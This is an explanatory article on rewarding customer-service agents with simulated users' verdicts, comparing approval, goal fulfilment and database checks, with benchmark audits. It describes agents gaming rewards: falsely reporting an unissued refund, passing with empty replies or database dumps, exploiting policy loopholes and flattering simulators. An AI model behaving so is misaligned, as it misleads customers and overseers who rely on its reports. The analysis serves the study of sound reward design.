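# Simulated-User Judgments of Task Success as Reinforcement Learning Rewards

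## Background: a language model that plays the customer and scores the agent

In this field, an agent is a language model that talks to a user and can also act on the user's behalf, for instance by changing an order in a company's software. Developers train customer-service agents partly through practice conversations, often with a second language model that plays the customer. This simulated user receives a description of a person with a problem, writes that person's messages and ends the conversation. In some designs it also reports whether the customer's request was met, or rates the agent, and the training procedure uses that judgment as the reward, which is the number the agent learns to increase. How well this works depends largely on the information available to the simulated customer.

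### A kettle, a lamp and an order system

Suppose a customer of an online household goods shop wants to return a kettle, with the refund going to the card used to pay for it, and exchange a lamp for the same model in black. The agent can handle both requests, but only by acting in the shop's order system. Each action is a tool call, a short structured command that looks up an order, opens a return or sends a refund to a named payment method. The order system carries out the command and sends the result back to the agent.

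The customer sees only the messages in the chat window. If the agent writes that it has refunded the card, the message looks the same whether or not the agent issued the refund.

A language model that plays this customer needs instructions, called the task brief, which the agent never receives. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025) describes the brief's two usual parts, a goal and a way of behaving. For the kettle and the lamp, the goal would cover both items and the insistence on the original card. The customer might be curt and give the order number only when asked. The agent has its own instructions, typically the shop's returns policy, and must find out what the customer wants by asking. An episode is one complete run, from the first message to the score.

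### How a reward changes the agent

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error: it acts, receives positive or negative rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a travel system that earns a positive reward whenever it completes a flight booking. The designer defines success and the system learns how to achieve it, so nobody has to write out an ideal conversation. However, the reward is the only statement of the goal that the training procedure has.

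A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another from a probability distribution. The same agent with the same customer will therefore handle the kettle differently on different tries, and training makes use of the variation. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained an extra network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the critic and uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines as follows:

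advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in those with a negative advantage. The full formula also limits how much one update can change the model, and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference version.

Suppose the agent attempts the kettle-and-lamp task eight times, and three attempts get a reward of 1 while five get 0. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each rewarded attempt gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each of the others about −0.77. If only one attempt in eight is rewarded, its advantage rises to about +2.65. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the hardest tasks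 can give the strongest signal because only a few attempts find the right answer. However, an attempt that fails the customer but is mistakenly scored 1, while the other seven get 0, receives the same +2.65.

In standard GRPO, every token of an attempt also shares one advantage. After a rewarded episode, the refund command, the apology and the closing pleasantry all become more likely, whichever of them led to the reward. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of dividing credit among the turns of a conversation and found that equal credit for every turn was enough. How they scored the conversation as a whole mattered more, and a score that gave more weight to early progress worked best.

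### One episode from start to finish

Before the simulated customer and the agent exchange any messages in the kettle and lamp episode, a developer writes the task brief or has a language model draft it from records of real conversations. A program loads a fresh copy of the order database, in which both items show as delivered.

The simulated user first asks to return a kettle. The agent asks for the order number and uses it to call the lookup tool. It then opens a return, chooses where the refund will go, and tells the customer what it has done. The customer brings up the lamp, and a few more messages and tool calls follow. The conversation ends when the simulated user writes a closing message with a signal that it is finished, or when it reaches a cap on the number of turns, which Qian and colleagues set at 16. The episode then receives a score for comparison with the other attempts, and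 the program resets the database for the next one.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, built a loop of this kind at the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Each brief combines a personality, which language models distilled from anonymised service logs, with a type of demand. Some simulated customers insist on one outcome, and others are open to an incentive. At each turn, the simulated customer produces a message, a satisfaction rating and a flag for whether to stop. When it chooses to stop, its final rating becomes the reward for the session. That rating depends on whether the agent resolved the problem and on the simulated customer's emotional state at the end.

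Meituan's agent learns from two other signals. A separate model grades each of the agent's turns against a list of service principles, awarding 0, 0.5 or 1 on each, and a penalty applies when the agent makes a costly decision such as paying compensation. But Gao and colleagues call the customer's final rating the anchor of the training.

### Who or what produces the score

A score for the kettle-and-lamp episode can come from the simulated user, from a separate judge or from a state check.

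The simulated user scores the agent using only its brief and the messages in the conversation. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to write a private assessment of the agent's latest reply before writing the next user message. The assessment includes a short train of thought and a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers limited the thoughts to what a user could observe, such as whether the reply covered every part of the request. This makes the simulator imitate a customer more faithfully, and by design it also excludes information in the order system from the assessment.

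A separate judge is a model that scores the episode without taking part in it. Naous and colleagues also ran this arrangement for comparison, using another language model to rate each reply. The developer decides what information the judge gets, and can provide only the messages or add the tool calls, the database and the expected result.

A state check is a program that compares the final database with the result the task calls for, for example that the kettle is marked as returned, the refund is assigned to the original card, and the black lamp is on order in place of the old one. τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail service tasks, scores agents this way. Someone has to work out the correct final state beforehand, and some tasks don't have one. Qian and colleagues use a language model to write the user's replies in their eight training environments, while fixed rules track whether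 the agent has completed the task. But in one of the eight, the agent has to persuade the user to accept an opposing claim, so success means a change in the user's attitude.

Suppose the agent refunds the kettle as store credit but tells the user that the money is going back to the card. The simulated user has no reason to object and may well give full marks. The state check fails the episode. A judge could pass or fail it, depending on whether it sees the refund command.

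Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, distinguish two roles that simulators play in work on agents. Simulators generate the user's turns, and they evaluate the agent's performance. Zhou and colleagues measure the two separately because a model that is good at one may not be good at the other. Meituan's simulated customer does both jobs, but Lin and Tomlin point out that the model playing the user need not be the one that scores the interaction. Naous and colleagues report that most earlier work on training simulators taught them only to write user messages and left the scoring to an outside judge.

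### Why the customer is simulated

Reinforcement learning needs so many conversations that Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, considered learning from scratch with real users impractical. Recorded conversations are a poor substitute because they cannot show how the customer would have replied if the agent had said something else. There were also too few of them in the era of spoken-dialogue systems, when an annotated collection typically held about a thousand, according to Schatzmann and colleagues.

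The number of conversations has grown since. A single UserRL training step uses 128 tasks with eight attempts at each, or 1,024 conversations. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task, and collected about 500 conversations, roughly half of one UserRL step. Simulated customers can be expensive too. Qian and colleagues used the open model Qwen3-32B as their training customer because stronger models were too expensive.

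A simulated user also makes tasks repeatable. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but a real customer returns a given kettle only once. The developer can restore the same database and brief for each simulated attempt. The simulated customer's wording will still vary because a language model writes it, so some of the difference between two scores comes from the customer rather than the agent.

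### From rules to language models

Researchers on spoken dialogue were simulating users long before language models. In 1997, as Schatzmann and colleagues recount, Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a simulator that chose each user action by looking only at the system's previous one. Because it had no goal, it could request a flight from New York and then, a turn later, a flight to New York. Later simulators had goals. In 2007 Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, added an agenda, a stack of things the user still had to say, with a goodbye at the bottom. They trained a tourist-information system on 60,000 simulated dialogues, giving it 20 points for success and subtracting one for every turn. When they tested it with 40 people, it recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations. Training against a crude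 simulator can evidently carry over to people, at least when the task is to find a bar or a restaurant and a program can check the answer.

Li and colleagues used an agenda to simulate a user buying cinema tickets. When the agent said it was ready to book, their simulator checked the tickets against the user's goal. *Composite Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning via Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adapted the same program to travel bookings and made it give the agent a reward at the end of each dialogue. So one program already played the user and scored the agent. But the user's goal was a table of required values, such as a destination city, which rules could compare with a booking entry by entry.

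Other researchers replaced the rules with neural networks trained on recorded dialogues, and more recently with general language models that follow a written brief. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) traces how simulated users have changed from cooperative customers with a clear task to vague, emotional ones with personalities, while rewards have grown from a single success signal to dedicated scoring models. A language model can play a far wider range of customers than an agenda could, but its verdict is a judgement about a conversation, with no rule fixed in advance for what earns a pass. Li and colleagues, who used hand-written rules partly for safety, had warned that an agent in training can easily learn the errors and loopholes of a simulator that learns its behaviour from data. The agent can then turn false dialogues into successes, which makes its measured quality misleadingly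 high.

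## Three meanings of task success: approval, goal fulfilment and correct records

When the simulated customer judges the kettle-and-lamp conversation a success, that might mean the customer is pleased, the customer got what the brief asked for, or the shop's records are correct. In most good conversations, all three are true. But they depend on different evidence, and an agent rewarded for only one can learn to neglect the others.

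### Definitions

Approval means the user, knowing only the brief and the messages, judges that the agent served them well. Developers usually record it as a rating above some threshold or a yes at the end of the conversation.

Goal fulfilment means that everything the brief asks for is in place when the episode ends. For the kettle and the lamp, this means a return is open, the refund is going to the original card and a black lamp is replacing the old one. If the brief asks for information, the agent must have given the right information. Goal fulfilment does not depend on the customer's opinion or the shop's policy.

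Records are correct when the database ends in the required state, which is the state a competent agent following company policy would have left. In that state, the customer's goal is fulfilled as far as policy allows, and everything unrelated to the request is unchanged. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, specify a required state for each of their 208 scenarios and require it to follow from the user's goal and the facts of the account. For example, if a customer wants to add $100 to a balance and has a valid source of funds, the balance must end $100 higher.

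Write b for the brief, m for the messages, p for the policy, s₀ for the starting state of the database and s for its final state. Then:

- approval depends on b and m
- goal fulfilment depends on b, m and s
- correct records holds when s = s*, where s* is the required state, worked out from b, p and s₀

(The messages matter to goal fulfilment only because some goals are requests for information.)

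The first line does not include s, so a simulated user that sees only b and m has to infer s from what the agent told it. Even if a developer asks it "Was your goal met?" instead of "Are you satisfied?", its answer is an opinion about goal fulfilment, and the agent can change that opinion without changing the database.

### Four endings for the kettle and the lamp

Suppose the shop's policy allows both the return and the exchange. The agent might complete both requests and say so clearly. It might complete neither because the returns tool keeps failing, and admit that it has done nothing. It might do nothing but tell the customer that the refund and the new lamp are on their way. Or it might complete both requests but write only "Your case has been updated", so the customer doesn't know what was done.

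| Ending | Approval | Goal fulfilment | Correct records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done and reported | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not done and admitted | Probably no | No | No |
| Not done but reported as done | Probably yes | No | No |
| Done but poorly explained | Probably no | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a GRPO group contains one attempt of each kind, and approval matches the more likely answer in each row. The rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the false report gets an advantage of +1 and the badly explained success gets −1. Training then makes the false report more likely and the real refund less likely.

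Rewarding correct records reverses those two signs, but it gives −1 both to the agent that admitted failure and to the one that lied. The difference matters to the customer, who can try again after learning that the return failed but will wait for money that isn't coming if they believe the false report.

The last two columns agree in every row, so these endings show only how approval differs from goal fulfilment and correct records. Those two differ from each other in harder cases, many of which appear in the benchmarks that developers use to score service agents.

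### How τ-bench and τ²-bench define success

τ-bench turns correct records into a program. As Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lost in Simulation*, an episode must meet two conditions. The final database must be identical to a single annotated outcome, which a listed sequence of required actions produces. The agent's replies must also contain all the information that the task calls for, and the program checks this by searching the replies for listed strings of characters. In symbols:

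reward = [s = s*] × [every required string appears in the replies]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The simulated customer's opinion plays no part.

Only actions that change the database can affect the first bracket. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' actions with those of successful reference runs. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing action cut the odds of success by 96%, and each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. The scoring rule explains part of this difference, since an unnecessary lookup doesn't change the database.

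τ²-bench, which Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *τ²-Bench*, keeps both of these checks and adds three others. A status assertion tests a named condition in the final state, for example that a phone has service. A natural-language assertion tests a statement about the conversation, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem. Action matching tests whether every required tool call occurs somewhere in the episode. Each task uses whichever of the five checks suit it.

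Success in the benchmark's new telecom tasks is judged by status assertions alone. The simulated customer also has 15 tools for reading the state of a mock phone and 15 for changing it, so the agent may have to talk the customer through a step such as switching off airplane mode. A program assembles each task from small faults, each with functions that create it, functions that repair it and assertions that test the repair. The program then confirms that the task stays unsolved until all the repairs are in place. This method yields 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues sampled 114.

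A telecom customer can check the phone to see whether mobile data works, so their approval can be based on part of s. They can catch a false report much more easily than someone waiting on a refund.

### Cases where the definitions disagree

Suppose the lamp was a clearance item, and the shop's policy rules out exchanging it. The agent explains this and processes only the kettle. The records are correct, the goal is half fulfilled, and approval depends on how the customer reacts to the refusal. Zhou and colleagues gave their human participants a separate survey answer for such cases, "No (policy issue)", alongside "No (task failed)" and three grades of success. They point out that a database match gives a correct refusal and a completed request the same score.

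A database check can also pass an agent that does nothing. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, the customer asks for something the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, showed that an agent returning empty replies passes all of these tasks. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, describe a τ²-bench task in which a customer asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the returns tool, and it passed because the database hadn't changed.

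A valid solution that the annotator didn't foresee causes the opposite error. In one τ²-bench scenario, an airline passenger wants to change a basic economy booking. The policy forbids this, and the answer key calls for a refusal. But the policy also allows cabin upgrades, and passengers in higher cabins can change their flights. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 therefore upgraded the passenger first and then changed the flights. This fulfilled the passenger's goal, but the state check scored it as a failure.

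Whether the records were correct depends on whether one reads the policy by its wording or by its purpose, and Anthropic's own documents differ on this. Its announcement, quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)". Its system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, called the same behaviour loophole exploitation. The card adds that the behaviour disappeared once the policy explicitly ruled out every route to a modification, which suggests that the policy text was at least as much to blame as the agent or the answer key.

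Most alternative solutions are less contentious. The answer key for another airline booking accepted only zero checked bags, although a booking with three free bags complied equally well. Cuadron and colleagues changed the key to accept either. Zhu and colleagues state the general rule that the reference should include every final state a successful agent could reach.

The customer may also change their mind, perhaps deciding to keep the kettle after hearing that the refund takes ten days. If the brief included this possibility, the required state should reflect it, though annotators can miss such a branch. In one τ-bench task, a passenger wanted to change a flight if the fee stayed under a limit, and otherwise to buy a new basic economy ticket. The original answer key contained no actions, so Cuadron and colleagues added the booking.

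If the simulated customer asks for a change that isn't in its brief, an agent that makes the change will fail the state check. Simulated customers do stray from their briefs. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% for the simulated user in the retail tasks, with critical errors at 12%. To handle this, Chuang and colleagues sort episodes by whether the goal was completed, missed because of the user's error, or missed because of the agent's error. For training, it is probably better to discard episodes that failed because of the user's error than to score them, because neither a 1 nor a 0 would accurately reflect the agent's conduct.

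Suppose a customer only wants to know how much money they would get back for a return. The database should stay as it is, so the records are correct whatever the agent replies. Approval is hardly more informative, because a customer who doesn't know the answer will accept any plausible figure. Only goal fulfilment requires the agent to give the right amount, and τ-bench approximates this criterion with the string search.

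That search can fail a correct answer. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a passenger who was cancelling two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent added $402 and $306 and answered $708. The required string was "1628", a total that included flights the passenger had asked to cancel, so the agent failed even though its database and all five expected actions were right. (The example is about flights, although the audit lists its tasks as retail.) The search can also pass a useless answer. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent can succeed on 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks by dumping the entire database into its reply.

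Finally, suppose the agent handles the kettle and the lamp perfectly, but also opens a return for a toaster that the customer means to keep. The customer isn't told about this return and approves. The goal in the brief is fulfilled, but the records are wrong. τ-bench would catch the error because it compares the whole database. Status assertions would catch it only if someone had written one that covered the toaster.

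However, the wider comparison can also fail agents for irrelevant differences. In BFCL v4, another benchmark of tool use, Vaghasiya and colleagues found that agents failed because of differences in punctuation and fields unrelated to the task.

Customers welcome some side effects. One τ-bench answer key required the agent to give a passenger a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allowed compensation only after the passenger had changed or cancelled the booking, and this passenger wanted to do neither. An agent that followed the policy would have failed the task, and the passenger, if asked for a rating, would presumably have preferred an agent that broke it.

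### How often the state checks are wrong

Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every τ-bench task by hand. They estimate that errors in the data limited the attainable score to roughly 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline briefs and 53 of the 115 retail briefs lacked necessary detail. For instance, a brief might tell the customer to pay with "the credit card" when the account held two cards and only one matched the answer key.

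Their corrected version, τ-bench Verified, produces quite different airline scores:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |

With the errors corrected, GPT-5 moves from last place to first. The errors affected the models' scores unequally, so a developer choosing among these three models on the original tasks could easily have picked the wrong one. In training, a wrong answer key rewards the wrong attempts. Retail scores changed less, and GPT-5's rose from 77.1% to 81.4%.

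The *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks on Princeton HAL's public agent leaderboard similarly lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known problems. Princeton HAL offers the other 26 as a clean subset. According to Cuadron and colleagues, τ²-bench has the same faults because it reused the airline and retail tasks without repairing them. Sierra, the company behind both benchmarks, has since added community fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks in the τ³-bench release, which Barres dates to 18 March 2026.

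The audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues gives the most direct estimate of how often the check is wrong. Three experts read the full records of 112 τ²-bench tasks attempted by the model Kimi K2.6, including the tool calls and database changes. They disagreed with the official result on 11 tasks, or 9.8%. The check had failed eight successful attempts and passed three unsuccessful ones. This was the lowest error rate of the four benchmarks in the audit. The two benchmarks that rely on language-model judges had error rates of 13.5% and 30.5%, but with a different agent and different tasks, so the comparison is loose.

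Zhu and colleagues sort such faults by two kinds of validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task exactly when it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity if a passing result means that the task really succeeded. The agent that gives empty replies exposes a lack of task validity, because it passes without knowing the airline rules. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

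### Which of them deserves the name of success

For a task like the kettle and the lamp, correct records is the best definition of success. It takes account of both the customer's request and the company's rules, and an agent can't improve its score by sounding confident. The audits mostly found faults in particular answer keys, which people have begun to repair. But even with correct keys, an agent can pass if it stays silent when it should refuse, or if it refunds the card and tells the customer it hasn't. τ-bench already adds a string search of the agent's messages because the database doesn't contain everything that matters.

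Goal fulfilment is closer to what people ordinarily mean by success. The customer came for a refund and a black lamp, and either got them or didn't. But an agent rewarded only for goal fulfilment would do best by granting every request, including those the shop's policy forbids. The definition could be changed to cover the goal only as far as policy allows, and to require that the agent explain any refusal truthfully. That is probably the best description of what a shop wants from its agent, but checking it requires both the database and someone to read the conversation.

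Vaghasiya and colleagues propose reporting tool use, task completion and the verified outcome separately instead of looking for a single pass mark. This is sensible for an evaluation, but GRPO training needs one number per attempt, so the developer must still decide how much each part counts.

Approval is the weakest of the three measures if success means that the agent did the task. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) found that 57.5% of the conversations their human raters considered satisfactory had failed. Yet only approval reflects a muddled explanation or a string of needless questions. Zhou and colleagues asked their participants how much effort the conversation took and whether they would use the agent again, and an order system records neither answer. Approval can also reflect a user's unscripted change of mind. Where a task has no required state, as in the persuasion environment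 of Qian and colleagues, the score has to come from a judgement about the user.

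## The case for rewarding the simulated user's own verdict

Some developers reward approval anyway, and they have reasons. Naous and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument, which has four premises:

1. The user is the one being served, so the user's opinion is what the agent should aim for.
2. Many tasks leave no database to check.
3. A rating given in the first person carries information that an outside judge lacks.
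4. One model call is cheaper than two.

If all four claims hold, a developer who already has a language model playing the customer should also use that model to produce the score. Each claim is true of some tasks but faces a serious objection.

### Whose opinion counts

An assistant exists to help its user. If someone asks for a wedding speech and likes the result, it is hard to see what more success would require. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) adds that reinforcement learning can aim directly at a user's satisfaction over a whole conversation, whereas earlier methods could only imitate recorded answers.

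But no real person is using the agent's work, so the simulated user's rating is a prediction of what a person would say, and it may be wrong. Ratings from the simulators that Naous and colleagues trained correlate only moderately with people's. Simulated customers can also be much easier to deal with than real ones. In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with real people, and between 82.4% and 84.4% when a leading commercial model played the customer.

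Parties other than the customer sometimes have a stake in the outcome too. For example, a customer may be delighted with a refund that the shop's policy forbids.

### Tasks without a database

When an agent comforts someone after a quarrel, no order system records whether it succeeded. Wang and colleagues trained an agent for this kind of conversation, using a simulated user with a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulated user reasons about its emotional reaction, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes its next message. The reward is the final score divided by 100. Training raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test of emotional support, close to the 82.4 scored by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

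However, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and the test. The agent learned to please that simulated user, and the test doesn't show whether a distressed person would feel any better. Wang and colleagues call the reward verifiable because the simulator derives each change in the score through written reasoning. A reader can follow that reasoning but has no outside fact to check it against. The agent also praised the user more often as training went on, which could be warmth or flattery.

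Training against a stricter simulated user did not help. Wang and colleagues built one that accepted the agent's approach 33.1% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the easier user, and revealed less about its feelings. The agent trained against it scored 66.4 on the original test. Even when the strict user did the grading, this agent scored 44.7, while the agent trained against the easier user scored 59.6. Wang and colleagues suspect that a reserved user gives a weak agent too little feedback to learn from.

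A task can also lack a database and still have a right answer. In most of the environments of UserRL, Qian and colleagues wrote the answer down in advance, so the model playing the user seldom has to give an opinion:

| Environment | The agent's task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Talk the user out of an opinion | The user model reports its own new position |
| Intention | Ask about details missing from a request | A second model call checks each question against a hidden list |
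| Turtle soup | Explain the twist in a strange story | A model call marks the explanation against hidden criteria |
| Telepathy | Guess what the user is thinking of | A model call compares the guess with the hidden answer |
| Search | Answer a factual question | A model call compares the answer with the known one |
| Travel | Learn the user's preferences and choose bookings | A model call recognises useful questions; choices earn fixed points against an answer key |
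| Function | Work out a hidden rule for numbers | A program compares the result with the correct number |
| τ-bench tasks | Serve airline and retail customers | τ-bench's own scoring |

Persuasion is the only task that rewards the agent based on the user's verdict. The simulated user starts out strongly agreeing with a statement. After each of the agent's arguments, a single model call produces both the user's reply and the user's new position on a seven-point scale. The reward is the number of points the user has moved towards strong disagreement, divided by six.

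In the intention environment, the call that writes the user's reply is not given the hidden list, and a separate call scores the questions. A question about an important missing detail earns 1, one about a moderately important detail 0.7, and one about a minor detail 0.4. A question that covers several details at once loses 0.2 for each extra one. In the travel environment, drawing out a preference earns 0.2, the best booking earns 1, and an acceptable one earns 0.8.

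These rewards arrive turn by turn, while GRPO needs one score per attempt. Writing r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards at successive turns, Qian and colleagues compared two ways of combining them:

- plain sum: r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …
- discounted sum: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ = 0.8

A correct guess worth 1 adds 0.64 to the discounted sum if it comes at turn 3 and about 0.21 if it comes at turn 8. It adds 1 to the plain sum in either case. With equal credit for every turn, an 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.565 across the eight environments when trained with the discounted sum, compared with 0.508 for the plain sum.

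The alternatives to equal credit assigned credit to each turn separately. Using the raw rewards made training collapse, because most turns, including useful questions, earn no reward. Neither of the other two schemes beat equal credit on average. One added discounted later rewards to each turn's own reward, and the other rescaled each turn's reward to between 0.5 and 1.

UserRL is weak evidence for rewarding a simulated user's opinion. Of the five environments that supplied training tasks, only persuasion used an opinion to set the reward. With the best setup for each environment, the 4-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 0.40 to 0.58 in persuasion and from 0.14 to 0.51 in travel, which has an answer key. The lack of a database is a good reason to use the user's verdict only if nobody can write down the answer beforehand.

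### What a user knows and a judge doesn't

Users leave a lot unsaid. Naous and colleagues point out that someone who gets an incomplete answer often rephrases the request without complaining. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected such unspoken reactions from 1,058 people, who privately noted why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. One person preparing for a trip found the checklist they received generic because it ignored the conference they were going to, but their next message only asked for a structured breakdown. Jin and colleagues found that frontier language models have difficulty inferring these thoughts from the conversation.

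This is good evidence that real users know things an outside judge does not, but it is also a reason to doubt that simulated users do. The traveller actually felt irritated, whereas a language model writes a simulated user's private thoughts from a brief and a conversation that a judge could also read. If the strongest models struggle to infer what a person thinks, a small model playing that person presumably will too.

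The brief contains information that isn't in the conversation, but a developer can show the brief to a judge. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), the judges read a summary of the user's goal that the assistant never saw.

Training simulators on real people's reactions may make the simulated reactions more informative. Phan and colleagues used data from Jin and colleagues to teach simulators to reason privately before each message. They then gave this reasoning to the agent as advice, but still based the reward on the task.

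After an episode, a coaching model reads the conversation, the simulated user's thought about a reply and the message that followed, and writes a short note on how the agent could have improved that reply. A copy of the agent that has the note then recomputes the probability of every token in the reply. Let Δ be the token's log-probability with the note minus its log-probability without it. An extra term in training reinforces each token with this weight:

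weight = σ(βΔ)

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the weight responds. Tokens that fit the coach's advice get more reinforcement than those that don't. The coaching raised scores in the UserRL environments from 29.54 to 31.09, averaged over nine models that took turns playing the user. The gain is modest, but outside the persuasion environment an agent cannot earn the task reward just by pleasing the simulated user.

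### The price of a second model

A separate judge requires running another model after every conversation, or even after every turn. Suh and colleagues used eight GPUs, with two training the assistant, two running the simulated user, and four running the pair of judges. One training run took about three days and 100,000 simulated conversations. If the simulated user had added a score to the messages it was already writing, the four GPUs that ran the judges would have been free for other work.

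Saving compute matters only if the agent learns as well from the score that uses less of it as from the one that uses more. When a task has a database, checking its state uses less compute than either score because it needs no model call.

### An experiment with hidden evaluations

Naous and colleagues measured both cost and quality. They filtered WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real people and ChatGPT, down to 135,901 English conversations. The logs contain no ratings, so the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write them. For every user message after the first, Gemini received the conversation up to and including that message and reconstructed what the user had probably thought of ChatGPT's previous reply.

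Besides the private thought and the rating from 1 to 5, each hidden evaluation records whether the assistant followed the instruction (yes, no or partially) and how the user reacted (critique, praise or neutral), with a few words of feedback for a critique or praise. Naous and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, on these evaluations and the users' messages. In use, the simulator must evaluate each reply without seeing any later messages.

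It is debatable how well these ratings reflect a user's view. In about 85% of the evaluations, the user had neither complained nor praised, so Gemini had little to go on except the quality of the reply. Much of what the simulators learned is probably Gemini's own judgment, phrased as a user's. The smallest simulator, with 4 billion parameters, also complained in only 55% of the turns where the real user had.

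Naous and colleagues then used this small simulator to train an assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO. The two models held eight three-turn conversations from each starting point, and the reward was the simulator's average rating over the turns. In parallel runs, an outside judge with 14 billion parameters gave the ratings instead. They tested the results on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real users, each with a checklist of 10 to 12 requirements, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge which requirements each answer met.

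| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Training compute (10¹⁹ operations) | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 28.78% ± 0.17 |
| Prompted only | Outside judge | 5.26 | 39.79% ± 0.70 |
| Prompted only | Simulated user | 2.10 | 40.52% ± 0.24 |
| Trained on messages | Outside judge | 5.29 | 40.59% ± 0.19 |
| Trained with hidden evaluations | Outside judge | 5.48 | 41.08% ± 0.97 |
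| Trained with hidden evaluations | Simulated user | 2.45 | 41.44% ± 0.63 |

With the trained simulator, using its own ratings as the reward beat using the judge's by 0.36 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either result. Those standard deviations cover three rounds of answers from the same finished assistant, so they don't include variation between training runs. This is best read as a tie in quality at 45% of the compute. Naous and colleagues call the quality gains relatively small and give as much weight to the compute saved.

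Part of the saving comes from comparing a 4-billion-parameter rater with a judge more than three times its size. Naous and colleagues also tried a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and with the trained simulator the assistant met only 34.82% of the requirements. The small simulated user succeeded where the small judge failed, but the two were different models, and Gemma may be better at rating replies than Qwen2.5-3B in either role. Even the prompted Gemma simulator, with no training in evaluation, produced an assistant that met 40.52%. The experiment has no run with the same Gemma model as an outside judge, which would separate the effect of the role from that of the model.

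Another weakness is that Gemini both wrote the evaluations used to train the simulators and graded the final answers, so an assistant might score well only because it was trained to match Gemini's preferences. This probably didn't matter much here, because the prompted simulator didn't use Gemini's evaluations, and the assistant trained on its rewards finished less than a point behind the best one.

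The kind of task limits the result more. The assistant is small, uses no tools and produces only text, all of which the user can read, so it never has to report an action, such as a refund, that the user can't see. The simulated users also judge only what a person could observe, so their ratings leave out deeper checks of fact. The experiment shows that a simulated user can replace a judge for requests of this kind, but it does not test agents that act out of the user's sight.

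### Assistants that people tried

Suh and colleagues tested their trained assistants with people. The assistants were copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that differed only in the simulated user used in training. One simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to act like a person. Another was the same model after further training on the messages of real WildChat users.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better reply each time. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user beat the untrained one in 58.1% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%) and the one trained with the role-playing model in 57.3%. The assistant trained with the role-playing model beat the untrained one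 in 50.6%, which is no better than chance.

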